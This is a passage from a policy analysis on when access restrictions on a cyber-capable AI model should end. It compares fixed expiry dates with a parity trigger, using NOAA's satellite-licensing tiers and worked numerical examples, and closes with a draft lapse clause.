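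Zerbini and Fradley suggest that a shortage of staff and money at NOAA may have caused part of the delay. The law also set no deadline for a finding and no consequence for failing to make one. The limit changed only after a campaign that Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, says he and Zerbini led. It would be unwise to rely on excluded users to organise a campaign every time.

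### The 2020 satellite-licensing rule

A second rule, which took effect on 20 July 2020, covers imaging of the whole world. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) criticises limits that merely follow foreign competitors, because they let American companies match those competitors at best. For example, American licences for radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, barred images sharper than 0.5 metres while some foreign companies sold images at 0.24 metres. Loosening the American limit to 0.24 metres would still have allowed a foreign company to move ahead by selling sharper images.

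The new rule sorts each satellite system by who else supplies comparable data:

| Tier | Who else supplies comparable data | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Few beyond those the law requires |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | Obey government orders to stop imaging an area temporarily; get an owner's consent before taking detailed images of its spacecraft |
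| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

As in export law, a restriction works only if the government can control the other suppliers. An order to stop imaging an area fails if a foreign supplier can continue to image it.

Satellite data count as comparable if they are a "market substitute", judged by sharpness, how often the satellite passes over, foreign governments' restrictions and other factors. The supplier must also offer them reliably to private buyers. NOAA (2022) applied that test when it listed foreign benchmarks. It left out India's Cartosat-3, which can image at 0.25 metres, because access to its data was "very constrained".

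The temporary conditions in Tier 3 last up to one year, with at most two one-year extensions, and the department that wants an extension must justify it. After three years, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request more time, and neither can delegate the request. The term starts when the government first gets data good enough to judge what the system can do, so officials know what to prepare for. The licensee must receive notice of any extension request at least 60 days before the condition expires.

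NOAA can move a system to a looser tier at once if a foreign company catches up. Even if nobody does, the temporary conditions end unless someone senior defends them. The government's online copy of the regulations, eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), still included these terms in August 2026.

The first set of conditions reached the three-year mark on 19 July 2023. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023) reported that NOAA removed 39 of them. The Secretary of Defense kept a small number and must justify them again each year. Umbra, whose radar satellites can image at about 16 centimetres, was one company that benefited. Its chief operating officer said in Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* (2023) that the company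 previously couldn't sell images that sharp. Foreign competitors sold 24-centimetre images in 2020, so a limit set to match them would have kept Umbra from selling sharper images until a foreign company did.

The military may have failed to make a convincing case, so the expiry doesn't show that it had learned to protect itself. The stakes also differ for AI, because the government can hide or move much of what it doesn't want satellites to see, while thousands of hospitals and water companies would each have to repair their own systems.

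The rule is weaker when a comparator disappears. Changes in the market can move a system only to a looser tier, and NOAA gave up the power to add conditions to a licence after issuing it. Comparators do disappear: by early 2022 NOAA had removed one constellation, TripleSat, from its list of foreign benchmarks. The government can still ask companies for restraint, as it did in 2026, but foreign supply limits what that achieves. In December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), relaying The New York Times, reported that the space official Kevin O'Connell said China could easily supply images of the same areas.

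### Nine months against a parity trigger

The two satellite rules suggest that ending restrictions on a fixed date and ending them at parity fail in different ways. An example shows how much this might matter. Suppose a restriction has a net benefit of 7 units a month before parity, measured as the harm it prevents minus the burden on those it shuts out. After parity, the net benefit is −2 units a month because the burden is larger than the harm it still prevents. The first comparable model arrives after 4, 7 or 14 months, each equally likely.

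One rule ends the restriction after nine months, and the other ends it when a comparable model appears. The second rule takes effect two months late because the judge needs time to test that model.

| Comparator arrives after | Nine-month term | Parity trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 18 | 24 |
| 7 months | 45 | 45 |
| 14 months | 63 | 94 |
| Average | 42 | 54.3 |

In the first row, the fixed term gains 28 before parity and loses 10 in the five months after parity. Most of the trigger's advantage comes from the 14-month case, where the fixed term expires five months before anyone else has the capability.

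On these figures, though, a 14-month fixed term would do better than a nine-month one. It would average 47, because its large gain when the comparator is late outweighs the extra months of pointless restriction when the comparator is early. Comparing the trigger with the nine-month term therefore overstates the trigger's advantage.

The trigger is also worth the trouble only if the lag is unpredictable. If the comparator were equally likely to arrive after 4, 6 or 8 months, which is closer to the lags testers have recently measured, an eight-month term and the trigger would both average exactly 38. A drafter who trusted those measurements could set a date and avoid the test, the judge and the disputes. But the measurements may not hold after a jump like Mythos Preview's, and large jumps are the most likely to prompt a restriction.

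False alarms reduce the trigger's advantage. Suppose that with probability p a mistaken finding ends the restriction after month 3, when it has gained only 21:

> average for the trigger = 54.3 × (1 − p) + 21 × p

This falls below the nine-month term's 42 once p exceeds about 37 per cent, and below the 14-month term's 47 once p exceeds about 22 per cent. A judge who used the strict test specified for Model R should make such mistakes far less often, but one who accepted developers' announcements might not.

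### Slow judges, withdrawn models and unfinished repairs

Delay is probably the more serious threat. A trigger that fires d months after parity averages 58.3 − 2d. It does worse than the 14-month term if the delay exceeds about six months, and worse than the nine-month term if it exceeds about eight. A 12-month delay, the median for foreign-availability findings in the 1980s, would lower the average to 34.3. An eight-year delay like Kyl-Bingaman's would lower it to −134.

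If the judge never rules on the trigger, the restriction becomes permanent. The average gain would shrink to 3 after three years and soon become negative.

Suppose a rival's closed model appears at month 4, its developer withdraws it at month 8, and the next comparator arrives at month 14. A trigger that works only once ends the restriction at month 6 and yields 24. The nine-month term yields 27, since the restriction becomes useful again in its last month. A clause that restored the restriction one month after the withdrawal and ended it again two months after the second comparator arrived would yield 55. Restoring the restriction would hurt customers who had built products on the model, so the clause should state from the start that access may be temporary.

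The −2 a month may also be too low just after parity, because a second comparable model can still add attacks, and these do most harm while defenders are repairing their software. Suppose the restriction is worth +3 a month for the first four months after parity and −2 after that. The trigger then averages 64.3, and adding two months' notice raises this to 70.3. If defenders had finished their repairs before the comparator arrived, the same notice would lower the average by 4. Whether to include a notice period therefore depends on how much of the repair work is done.

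### Combining a trigger with dates

A rule can use parity as its main condition and add dates and checks to limit the damage when the judge is hasty, slow or wrong:

| Addition | Failure it prevents | Cost to those shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum period of 6 months | A false alarm soon after the restriction starts | They wait even if a real comparator arrives within weeks |
| Latest date of 18 months | A judge who never rules | None; the risk falls on the public if there is still no comparator |
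| Notice of two months | Wider access before defenders have prepared | Two more months without access |
| Second test | A lucky pass or a flawed first test | They wait for more testing |
| Staged widening | One mistake that opens the model to everyone | The last groups wait longest |

In the example, the minimum period would keep a false alarm in month 3 from ending the restriction until after month 6, when the restriction has gained 36 on average instead of 21. The trigger would then do better than the nine-month term unless false alarms occurred more than about 67 per cent of the time. The minimum wouldn't delay a correct finding in this example, because none takes effect before month 6, but it would if the lag were one month.

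A latest date of 18 months limits the harm from a judge who never rules, leaving an average of 39. But it could do serious damage if a comparable model took much longer to appear than anyone expected. If one appeared after 24 months, the trigger alone would yield 164, while adding the latest date would cut this to 126 by ending the restriction while it was still useful. The satellite rule's solution seems right here. It lets a senior official extend the restriction, but the official must do so personally, give reasons, and repeat the process every year.

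A second test is worth having when the first is unreliable. If 30 per cent of first tests gave a false alarm, the trigger would average 44.3 with one test and 50.1 with a second that took another month and made independent errors. If the first test never gave false alarms, adding the second would lower the average by only 2. A second test that used the same tasks or the same flawed harness would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, so it would provide much less evidence.

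These additions remove much of the trigger's advantage. With a second test and two months' notice, the restriction ends five months after parity or at the 18-month limit, whichever comes first, and the average falls to 49, only slightly better than the 14-month term's 47. If defenders still need four months for repairs, the averages are 69 and 60.3, so the extra waiting is useful in that case. Running the second test during the notice period would save a month either way.

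Widening access in stages makes the wait easier to bear. In the first stage, small security firms and researchers could apply for vetted access, and in the second, the service could open to everyone. The people with the strongest claim to the model would then get it first, and if the first stage proved to be a mistake, the model would not yet be on general sale.

### How long defenders should have

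Plans to give defenders a head start differ in what ends it. The early access in Executive Order 14409 ends after 30 days at most, while Project Glasswing's limited access was to end when Anthropic had better safeguards. Neither plan requires repairs to be finished first. Carlini and colleagues' account of Glasswing implies that defenders lose their head start when a comparable rival model appears, though its appearance doesn't entitle anyone else to use Anthropic's model.

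Computer security's 90-day convention for publishing flaws shortens the wait if a patch comes early. The satellite rule can instead lengthen a restriction if preparations are unfinished. A department that wants an extension must show, among other things, that the government can't yet manage the risk without the restriction.

Repairs are slow enough for the choice to matter. In Project Glasswing's first six weeks, maintainers patched 75 of about 530 serious flaws. At that pace, they would patch about 107 more during a 60-day notice period, and patching all 530 would take roughly ten months in total. The pace could change a lot, and users must still install each patch. But a restriction that lasted until every repair was finished might never end, because some owners never update their software. It would also give vetted companies that profit from exclusive access a reason to work slowly. A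 drafter could shorten the notice period if repairs are completed early, and require an official to justify any extension if they are unfinished.

For Model R, the clause on what lapses might read:

> After a first pass, the Developer must accept applications from any security firm or research institution whose identity and defensive purpose it can verify. The limit on customers ends 60 days later if a second test has confirmed the result, or after 30 days if maintainers have by then patched 90 per cent of the serious flaws that Model R's users have reported. It may not end within six months of the Institute receiving Model R. It ends after 18 months whatever the test results, unless the minister personally shows that it still prevents serious harm and that defenders cannot yet manage the risk another way. Each extension lasts at most one year. If the Institute discovers that a pass was mistaken,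 the Developer must restore the limit within 14 days. This clause does not permit anyone to publish Model R's weights.

The shorter notice would also have to leave time for any appeal. R's comparator must be open-weight, so its developer can't withdraw it, and the clause doesn't need a rule for comparators that leave the market. It would need one if it accepted closed comparators.
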